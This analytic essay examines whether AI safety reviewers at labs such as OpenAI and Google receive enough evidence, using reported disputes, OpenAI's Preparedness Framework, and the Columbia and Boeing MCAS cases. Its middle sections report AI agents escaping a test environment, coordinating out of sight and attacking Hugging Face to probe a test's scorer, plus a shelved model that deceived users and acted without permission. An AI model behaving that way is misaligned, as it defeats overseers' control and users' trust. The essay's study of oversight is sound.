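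Gennai disputed this. She said reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. Bloomberg reported the same month, in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, that Gennai had overruled her team's assessment. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed an expanded list of risks to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with added protections.

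The reviewers had documented Bard's faults, so any information gap lay between them and the senior leaders. If the leaders read the original recommendation and launched anyway, they overruled their reviewers. If they read only a softened version, as the unnamed sources claim, someone misdescribed the evidence before it reached them. Gennai's answer leaves a third possibility, that the leaders received a fuller list of risks but never learned that the two people who had studied those risks wanted to stop the launch. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle most of this, but the public has only second-hand descriptions of them.

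### One week to test GPT-4o

The dispute over GPT-4o concerns how much evidence OpenAI had time to gather. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date. The protocol was meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and GPT-4o was its first big trial. One source said "We basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

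OpenAI's account matches theirs unusually closely. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said the week was enough to complete them. The team had held practice runs and lined up human testers in several cities so it could start as soon as the model arrived. Held said that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners", and promised more time in future. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing its own unnamed sources, that nine days had been available, which may be a different way of counting the same period.

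The preparedness team had the results and had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse them. Nobody has claimed that the team hid results from the group. The group apparently received what it was due, but too late to examine it at length, much like the outside member of a thesis jury in Aghion and Tirole's example. Deeper tests that the team might have run in a second or third week count as evidence never gathered. The public record doesn't show which tests those would have been or whether they would have changed anything, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

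The company also had a fallback. In April the representative agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it easier to object, since a bad result would not have meant cancelling the launch. The fallback could help only with problems that testers found within the week.

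Critics often cite two other remarks alongside this case, but both are weaker evidence about GPT-4o than they look. William Saunders, a former research engineer, described on a podcast "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February, three months before the launch. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he had helped lead a team that worked on future AI systems, and the Post's account doesn't say he took part in these tests.

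### Warnings about monitoring

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company's newest models were not being properly monitored during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a September New York Times story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. The reporters saw the messages. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

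In the full story, carried by DT Next, two employees said staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that executives either dismissed them or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He conceded "a need to move faster" and said the company had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

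The emails make this complaint better documented than most from unnamed staff. They are strong evidence that executives received a warning, though the public has not seen their full text. The only evidence that nothing changed is the employees' own account. The story discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers a reason to want to see the emails themselves.

Two kinds of failure combined here. The employees told the executives, who could have improved monitoring, that it was thin, and the executives overruled them. As a result, if the employees were right, the company did not gather evidence about what its models were doing, so neither side had it. Like the NASA engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing, the employees needed permission to find out whether there was a problem.

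### The attack on Hugging Face

Months after those emails, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased system, according to Fortune (2026).

The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own test only four days later, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On July 20, it concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. Until then, a safety reviewer at OpenAI who asked for a list of incidents involving these models could have received an honest list of every incident the company knew about that still omitted the most serious one.

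METR, which investigated with access granted by OpenAI, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The messages would have alarmed almost any reviewer. They were recorded, so investigators could count them afterwards, but OpenAI had not turned them into a warning while the attack was under way. Even a reviewer with full access would have needed to know where to look, or to have a monitor that flagged the board.

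Investigators also revised the explanation of the attack. Fortune's July story, based on OpenAI's disclosure, described the break-in as an attempt to steal test answers. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. In late September, another group of engineers and researchers published further findings, including the agents' attempts to message Anthropic's Claude. A reviewer who ended their review in July would have missed some of the behaviour and probably recorded the wrong motive.

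The incident is relevant to the earlier warnings, but it doesn't prove that heeding them would have prevented the attack. It is unclear from DT Next's text whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered this test. Later events suggest that there was a real gap in monitoring. When a model reached the internet in September, monitors flagged it within minutes, but a retrospective review then found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed.

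Some experts told Fortune that the models might already have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. If they were right, OpenAI's reviewers learned from the attack what they should have learned from testing about the models' hacking ability. The rule depends on a model's capability, so executives could not follow it while they underestimated that capability.

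### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done for users. Jain said it was also more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

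In this case, the evidence reached a decision-maker who acted on it. Reviewers seem to have had several advantages that they lacked in other cases. OpenAI had the results before the launch and was willing to give up the date, whereas GPT-4o's launch date had determined how long testing lasted.

The tests also compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a similar model already on sale. Reviewers needed only a ranking to conclude that the new model was worse, and such tests seem to rank models more reliably than they estimate failure rates. Reviewing a much more capable model requires judging whether it is safe in absolute terms, which is considerably harder.

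The deployment team and the reviewers also had less to disagree about, because a model that misleads its users is a bad product as well as a safety problem. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the two sides wanted similar things, so the team had little reason to slant its reports.

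OpenAI also lost fairly little by stopping. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base for later versions. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny, having paused training of its most capable models the week before. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, but releasing a less obedient model days after the pause would have been awkward to defend.

The account comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Jain has not said publicly who made the final choice, whether anyone argued for release, or how much of the underlying evidence the decision-maker read. The case shows that internal tests can stop a launch when the failures they find are visible and make the product worse. A model that is both more dangerous and more useful would be a harder test of the same process.

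### How many cases turn on access?

The table sorts the seven failures by whether existing records would have helped the person who lacked information.

| Case | Kind of failure | Best public evidence | Would access to existing records have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India test | Bypassed; also withheld from the directors | Microsoft's admission | Yes for the directors; the safety board first needed to know that the test existed |
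| GPT-4 enhancements | Misdescribed | Insider interviews | Yes, and the approval records settled it |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Attempted bypass through misdescribed legal advice | Sworn testimony | Yes, and asking the lawyer settled it |
| Bard | Disputed: misdescribed or overruled | Unnamed staff; Gennai's reply | Only if leaders saw a softened version |
| GPT-4o | Perhaps never gathered | Unnamed staff; partial confirmation by OpenAI | Little, because time was short |
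| Monitoring warnings | Overruled, so evidence was not gathered | Emails seen by reporters | No |
| Hugging Face | Not gathered in usable form | Investigations by OpenAI and METR | Partly, if someone had known where to look |

Access to existing information would clearly have helped in three of the seven cases. In all three, the missing fact was whether a review had taken place or whether the company needed one. None of the seven clearly shows a deployment team hiding test results from a safety reviewer, which is the main risk in the theory. Bard comes closest, but there the reviewers had the evidence, while the leaders above them may not have.

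Leaks probably overstate the share of overruled objections and understate the share of hidden evidence, though nobody knows by how much. Reviewers know when an executive has overruled them and may be angry enough to call a reporter, but they can't leak a bad test that colleagues have hidden from them. The dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements became public only because Toner asked for the paperwork, and nobody can say how many similar statements went unchecked.

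Leaks also leave out most reviews that worked. When an engineer reports a bad result, gets another two weeks and fixes the problem, it doesn't make the news. We know OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the company announced it, and companies can choose which successes to announce. Seven disputes over about four years therefore can't show how often reviews fail.

Money and law affect who speaks. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. Few people would do that over a minor complaint, so some ordinary cases from those years have probably never come out. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them and that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

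Several former OpenAI insiders then testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, but only about OpenAI. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. The public hasn't seen emails from employees at those companies warning executives beforehand. Perhaps nobody sent any, or nobody showed them to a reporter.

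## What do company rules let reviewers see and decide?

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether a model had to go through a safety review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now has written rules on that question, and on who reads the evidence and who decides. Version 2 dates from April 2025. OpenAI has added other documents since, but when it published one in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

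### Which models get a review

The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model needs a review if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no earlier report on safeguards covers the risk.

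In practice, this covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that only staff will use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. A change to an existing model can also trigger a review, for instance if the company publishes the model's weights or a small update makes it unexpectedly capable.

When it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. This rule would have helped Mira Murati in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, because the lawyers' view would not have been final.

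However, the group can only rule on models it knows about. Someone first has to notice that a minor update has become much more capable, most likely the people training and testing it. OpenAI's rules don't require them to tell the group about models they consider exempt. The India test went wrong at this step, because the safety board apparently didn't know there was anything to review.

### From test scores to a Capabilities Report

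Each model the rules cover first undergoes a set of automated tests. For every test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, add any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them, and send the report to the advisory group.

OpenAI doesn't name the team that writes the report, but the preparedness team is the obvious candidate. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's first version from 2023, gave that team the job of driving the technical work, and in February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still described it as the team that measured dangerous capabilities. Its present role is less clear because press reports and the company disagree about whether the team still exists.

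After reading the report, the group can recommend safeguards if it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, recommend no further action if it concludes that the model hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might be expert red-teaming, a laboratory study, an outside evaluation or "any other activity requested by SAG" (the advisory group). The last option is the group's broadest right to obtain evidence, because it lets the group ask for tests that nobody had planned.

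The hacking example from earlier shows how that right could go unused. The model's reported score was 20%, below the limit of 35%, so the group could reasonably have ended its review there. OpenAI's testing rules should have prevented the mistake, because they call for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. The 10 refusals would have shown that the testers had used the wrong version, and the 12 crashes belonged among the noteworthy observations. But if the report left out both facts, the group would have had no particular reason to ask for a deep dive.

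A high score, which makes a model look less safe, leads to more work, during which someone will probably discover if the test was faulty. A low score can end the inquiry, so mistakes that make a model look safer are more likely to go undetected.

OpenAI is stricter about models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). If it finds sandbagging, it intends either to find a testing method that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. OpenAI has no equally specific rule for tests that crash, though it says it allows for uncertainty in its test results.

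OpenAI adds in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model was. This is a sensible response to missing evidence, as long as the people making the judgment know what is missing.

Outsiders can't check the scores that trigger concern. ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests in the framework. Setting the scores in advance should stop anyone from moving the limit after a bad result, but a reviewer would need a dated copy of the original limits to be sure nobody had.

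### The Safeguards Report

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards before release. Staff then compile a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and matches each to specific protections. It also covers how well those protections work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations of the information. For each safeguard, staff are supposed to choose how to measure its effectiveness and set a pass mark.

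For example, OpenAI might argue that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals. Its staff could support this with the results of expert attacks, including the effort they took, or with the number of successful attacks on earlier models. If the danger is that the model itself misbehaves, staff could train a hostile version and check how often the monitors catch it.

The advisory group can say it is confident in the safeguards and recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. In the terms used earlier, this stage is closer to "block unless shown safe", because the group needs reasons to be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release. At the capability stage, the absence of a worrying score can be enough.

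A reviewer should learn from the limitations section, for instance, that red-teamers attacked only one component of a monitoring system, a point Anthropic had to clarify in its own report. The author will include this only if they consider it notable.

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones and little new stress-testing. The group may therefore judge a new model partly on evidence about an older one, and a monitor that caught a clumsy model might miss a more skilful one. OpenAI partly allows for this by requiring that, if it discovers a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability.

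If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it also promises to "validate the information being received" and review the safeguards again. A reviewer would want the information validated earlier, when the first report arrives. Deep dives can do this for capability tests, but only if the group orders them.

Another instruction could discourage the group from looking further. OpenAI says the group will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That makes sense when a reviewer knows what is wrong, but a reviewer who suspects that a report is incomplete doesn't know what to target and may need to ask for something disruptive, such as the complete run files.

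The group must also consider dangerous models that other companies have already released, including any public evidence about their safeguards. The deployment team has no special knowledge to share here, because the evidence concerns competitors' models. OpenAI's rules let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

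### Does the group have a right to the raw evidence?

OpenAI makes the advisory group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports and "all other relevant materials". That phrase could cover transcripts, logs, test settings and checkpoints, or only what the report writers attach. OpenAI doesn't say who decides what is relevant, and it doesn't state that members can open the underlying files without asking the team that holds them.

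OpenAI's security rules, however, limit access to systems and data according to a person's job and need to know, and the company promises especially strict limits for models at the High level. Companies have good reason to restrict access, because stolen weights could do great harm. But a reviewer would then need permission to look at the models that most need reviewing, unless the company counts membership of the review group as a need to know.

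None of this proves that members lack access. They are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, and some can probably open the files through their ordinary jobs. But a member from a department without that access might have to rely on a colleague's description.

Outside experts can help the group only with the evidence it receives. A virologist could tell the group that results are more alarming than they look, but wouldn't know about a trial that staff had left out. In December 2025, OpenAI said it would also set up a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its teams (Coulton, 2025). These advisers could help staff design better tests even if they never see a release report.

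Ordinary employees have the right to ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who remembers a disastrous run could notice that it is missing from the summary. This works best if the engineer asks before the launch and the summary is detailed enough to show that the run was left out.

### Who decides

The advisory group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes the final decision on release and can accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions within the group.

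Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by talking at length. The group therefore can't make the company wait for the extra tests it has a right to request. For example, the chief executive could approve a release the day after the group asked for a three-week deep dive.

The group therefore can't use the defence Aghion and Tirole describe, which is to withhold approval until the evidence arrives. It can recommend against a release for lack of evidence, but the deployment team needs someone else's approval.

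There is a reasonable case for the rule. Without it, an advisory committee could block a release by never finishing its review, even though nobody gave it a veto. Some decisions, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, also can't wait for a meeting. But OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure for risks that develop quickly, and it doesn't limit the filibuster clause to emergencies. It also doesn't guarantee the group a minimum time to study a report, so the rules would allow another one-week review like GPT-4o's.

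OpenAI commits not to deploy a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But the leader who makes the final judgment on whether the safeguards are sufficient may also want to release the model.

Bypassing the group might also leave less of a record than overruling it. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Directors can later read the group's objection if the chief executive rejects a recommendation, but there may be no objection on record if the chief executive decides before the group has met.

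The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees Leadership and can review its decisions and require information from it. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is the strongest formal check in the framework, but it depends on the directors learning about a problem, and under the framework their information comes from the executives whose decision they are checking.

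OpenAI's original plan, from December 2023, said the advisory group would send all its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", according to Asian Lite's *OpenAI gives board veto power on risky AI*. Version 2 doesn't promise this. The company may still send the reports, but a director relying on the published text would have to ask, as Helen Toner did about the GPT-4 enhancements.

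The table shows the rights under version 2.

| Person or body | What they can see | Tests they can demand | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Both reports and "all other relevant materials"; direct access to raw files not stated | Deep dives and further safeguard tests | Recommends; settles unclear cases of which models need review |
| Outside experts, if invited | Evidence produced for the group | Not stated | Give an opinion only |
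| Leadership | The group's recommendation and reasons; direct access to raw files not stated | Not stated, but it provides the resources | Makes the final decision, with or without the group |
| Safety and Security Committee | Company processes, and information it requires from Leadership | Not stated | Can review decisions |
| Full board | Not stated separately | Not stated | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |
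| Other employees | A summary on request, with limits | Not stated | Can report suspected violations |

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sets a much lower bar for harm, covering risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

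The most useful addition for a reviewer is a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. If OpenAI had approved a model on the assumption that it couldn't leave its test environment, everyone would then know after a single escape that the approval needed to be reconsidered. The advisory group's recommendations inform this justification, as do outside experts' views "as available and appropriate".

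The new framework adds little to the group's formal powers. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework appendix that contains the filibuster clause for details of who reviews and decides. The group and several executives can now propose changes to the new document, but the legal department oversees the process. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee risk for EU purposes, so a second board might ask questions.

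Staff who discover a safety incident must notify "appropriate internal teams", but OpenAI doesn't say whether these include the advisory group. The group could therefore hear late, or not at all, about an incident involving a model it had approved. Another gap is that the new framework covers only some cases of internal use, all involving models that get around oversight.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that by August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the reason was that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In version 2, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not yet specified the safeguards a Critical model would need, and version 2 required it to halt further development in that case until it had specified them.

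Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that on August 7 OpenAI paused any Astra work that didn't yet meet tighter security requirements, and said it was following the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model and set out safeguards for that level. Whether the partial pause satisfied the framework's instruction to halt depends on when OpenAI had settled the safeguards, which is hard to establish from outside. Either way, OpenAI's reviewers had to judge the most dangerous model it had built while colleagues were still working out the rules for it.

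The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared yet. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this. In November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the Preparedness Framework as combining automated tests with deeper expert assessments, as in version 2.

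According to OpenAI's chief scientist, as reported by Constantin, the company's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face attack because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company applies its strictest oversight only to models it has classified as dangerous, misclassifying a dangerous model removes both the protection and the evidence that would reveal the mistake. A rewrite of the rules would need to fix this weakness.

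OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Before a release, however, Leadership can proceed while the advisory group is waiting for an answer.

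### "May be reviewed"

The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described in its November post improve the timing of review. Version 2 covers internal agents only if they are significant and a substantial step up in ability, whereas the November rule appears to cover every frontier model that staff start to use. The difference matters because employees may give these models access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems, according to the summary of the post in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

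The advisory group's role is less clear, because OpenAI wrote only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This wording fits two readings. OpenAI may have added many smaller reviews, for instance of a research environment, and may send only the important ones to the group, which would keep its full role for releases. Or the group's involvement may have become optional in cases where version 2 made it responsible for the assessment.

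If the group sees only some determinations, someone else chooses which ones. A team that considers its model unremarkable may not refer it. OpenAI could prevent this by publishing the conditions that require a referral, or by giving the group a list of every stage review, including those it wasn't asked to join.

The company has also made it easier in practice to stop a model. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. To use it, a reviewer would need the authority to give that order, and it is unclear who has that authority.

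### How far other companies' rules resemble OpenAI's

OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel documents in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features common across the industry, including plans to test models without underestimating their capabilities, timetables for testing, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight.

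Reviewers can't learn much about their own rights from these similarities. A company that promises internal oversight could create a committee with a veto or appoint an adviser who reads a summary after the launch. METR warns that each policy is unique, and the tests differ as well. According to Kumari, Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual attacks by specialist teams. In its documents on the Gemini models, the company reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities, so a reviewer there might need both sets of results to understand a model.

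The review process Anthropic described for Claude Mythos Preview differs from OpenAI's in two ways that affect what a reviewer learns. A named officer, rather than a committee, assesses the evidence, so it is clearer who should have read it. Colleagues also comment on the material first, so an engineer who remembers a failed run could mention it then, if invited to comment. OpenAI's published procedure has no such step before the advisory group receives a report.

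## Does independence help or hurt a reviewer's access to evidence?

An engineer who remembers a failed run is more likely to mention it to a reviewer at the next desk than to a committee that meets elsewhere. A company could therefore give reviewers better evidence by placing them inside the deployment team. But those reviewers would depend on the team for information, and perhaps for pay and promotion, so they might hesitate to object. Reviewers in a separate department can object more freely but hear less about what the team has seen.

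Suppose an embedded reviewer sees 90% of a model's serious problems but objects to only 40% of those, because every objection delays colleagues they like. A separate reviewer sees 40% and objects to 90% of those. Both object to 36% of the problems (0.9 × 0.4). If the company lets the separate reviewer open the team's files, and they then see 70% of the problems, they will object to 63%. The company would get the same result if it protected the embedded reviewer's career and they then objected to 70% of what they saw. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why moving a reviewer into or out of the team may achieve little, while giving a separate reviewer more access, or making it safer for an embedded one to object, could achieve a lot.

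Embedding also lets reviewers see when tests are run, so they know that results exist, which is the knowledge that reviewers lack in Dye's model of disclosure. A reviewer who is involved early can change the AI model while changes are still easy, for instance by asking the team to remove dangerous material from the training data. A reviewer who reads a finished report can do little except approve, delay or object. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people tell less to a superior who might overrule them, so a team may tell a friendly adviser things it would keep from a reviewer with the power to block deployment.

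The case for separation holds even if embedded reviewers aren't timid. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, observed that people who use a financial model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A reviewer at an AI company who shares a team's hopes might likewise search for bugs behind an alarming score on a hacking test but accept a reassuring one without checking it. Each decision could be honest, and the reviewer would still end up with a biased picture. A reviewer who helped choose the test settings would also have to criticise their own work.

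### How responsible-AI staff obtain cooperation

Technology companies employ people to make AI products fairer or more ethical, but these staff usually can't order a product team to do anything. Several groups of researchers have interviewed them about how they get help.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim, Chang and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Where a company offered few resources or rewards for fairness work, practitioners often "piggybacked" on something the team already had to do, such as a privacy assessment. They also turned their concerns into numerical metrics, which engineers were used to working with. These tactics helped, but practitioners worried that the tactics compromised the work. A team will answer a question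 on a compulsory privacy form but may never discuss a concern that fits neither the form nor a metric.

Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and that ethical problems were hard to quantify where managers rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations cut staff off from the knowledge and relationships they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. In 26 interviews for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) also heard about misaligned incentives and companies that acted mainly under outside pressure.

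Most of these interviewees worked on fairness or ethics rather than catastrophic risk, and a product manager might describe the same events differently. Their accounts still suggest a weakness in the argument for embedding reviewers. If a reviewer gets evidence through colleagues' goodwill, a reorganisation that moves three helpful engineers to other teams could cut off most of the reviewer's access without anyone deciding to.

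### The pictures of Columbia's wing

The space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of foam about two feet long broke off the external fuel tank and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2013). During re-entry on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven astronauts.

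Engineers knew about the strike within a day but couldn't see the damage, partly because the launch cameras lacked the necessary resolution (investigation findings, carried by Spaceflight Now). Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to request military images. Page's request was the first of three, and the accident board counted at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage (board's account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now).

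NASA never took pictures of the possible damage to the space shuttle Columbia from the foam strike. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures, and stopped the effort to get them when nobody could name one. She didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. They had sent their own request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took it for a wish rather than an operational need. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the situation was unsafe. The board concluded that they had been required to prove this, a reversal of NASA's usual burden of proof.

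Information got worse as it moved up to the managers. The engineers eventually judged that the damage probably didn't threaten the shuttle, but their analysis had large uncertainties. Another manager condensed their presentation into a short spoken briefing for Ham's team that left out most of those uncertainties.

NASA also had safety staff to catch this kind of mistake. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) says investigators expected to find these staff deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management. Instead, they often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for funding and lacked the means to do detailed analyses of its own. It therefore had the main drawback of embedding, dependence on the people under review, without the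 detailed knowledge that is supposed to make up for it.

Independence alone had not helped either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel as "independent, but often not very influential". In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, described the shuttle as mature and recommended much less NASA oversight of contractors. The advisory panel warned that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer, wrote to President Clinton to defend having a government team and a contractor team check each other's work. NASA followed Kraft's advice anyway. Between 1993 and 2003, the number of civil servants working on the shuttle at NASA headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

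The board tried to separate reviewers from the programme's budget while keeping them close to its engineering. It proposed an independent technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. The authority would own the hazard analyses, decide which events counted as anomalies, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to waive technical requirements. A team that wanted a waiver would have to show the authority its evidence.

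NASA set up a version of this authority and soon reorganised it, giving much of the role to engineers and safety staff at its space centres. On later flights, crews also routinely inspected the heat shield in orbit, so engineers didn't have to justify asking for pictures.

The clearest sign of changed behaviour came before the shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally recorded that the shuttle should not fly because they still considered the foam a danger. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections but approved the launch, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. The reviewers had the evidence and used it, and a named decision-maker overruled them openly, whereas in 2003 the concerns had faded before they reached anyone who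 could weigh them.

The safety record is weaker evidence of whether the reform worked. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing a crew, but it had lost only two shuttles in the first 113 flights. Even with no improvement on that rate, it would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 safe flights. NASA also changed the fuel tank and added inspections, so nobody can credit the result to the technical authority alone.

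AI companies would find part of the board's design hard to copy because they have few settled technical standards. NASA had thousands of written technical requirements, and an engineer who wanted to depart from one had to request a waiver, so the reviewer learned that something was unusual. An AI team can make a risky choice without requesting a waiver from anyone. AI companies also compete with one another, whereas NASA had no rival about to launch a shuttle. Finally, a picture of the shuttle's wing could have shown a hole, but a reviewer who suspects that a model is hiding an ability has no equally decisive evidence to request.

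### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017.

The FAA can't inspect every part of a new airliner itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and they worked among its engineers, which makes them the closest parallel to reviewers embedded in an AI deployment team. The FAA's staff correspond to reviewers who work separately from that team.

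Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. The software activated only when the plane had both a steep angle to the airflow and a strong acceleration, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the acceleration requirement, so a single faulty angle sensor could now activate the software.

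In a 2020 report, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA revised certification documents that described the change. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments. Boeing maintained that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS during certification. Both accounts can be true in a sense, because some people at the FAA had seen the new version fly, but the people who needed to reassess it apparently had no document showing that a reassessment was needed.

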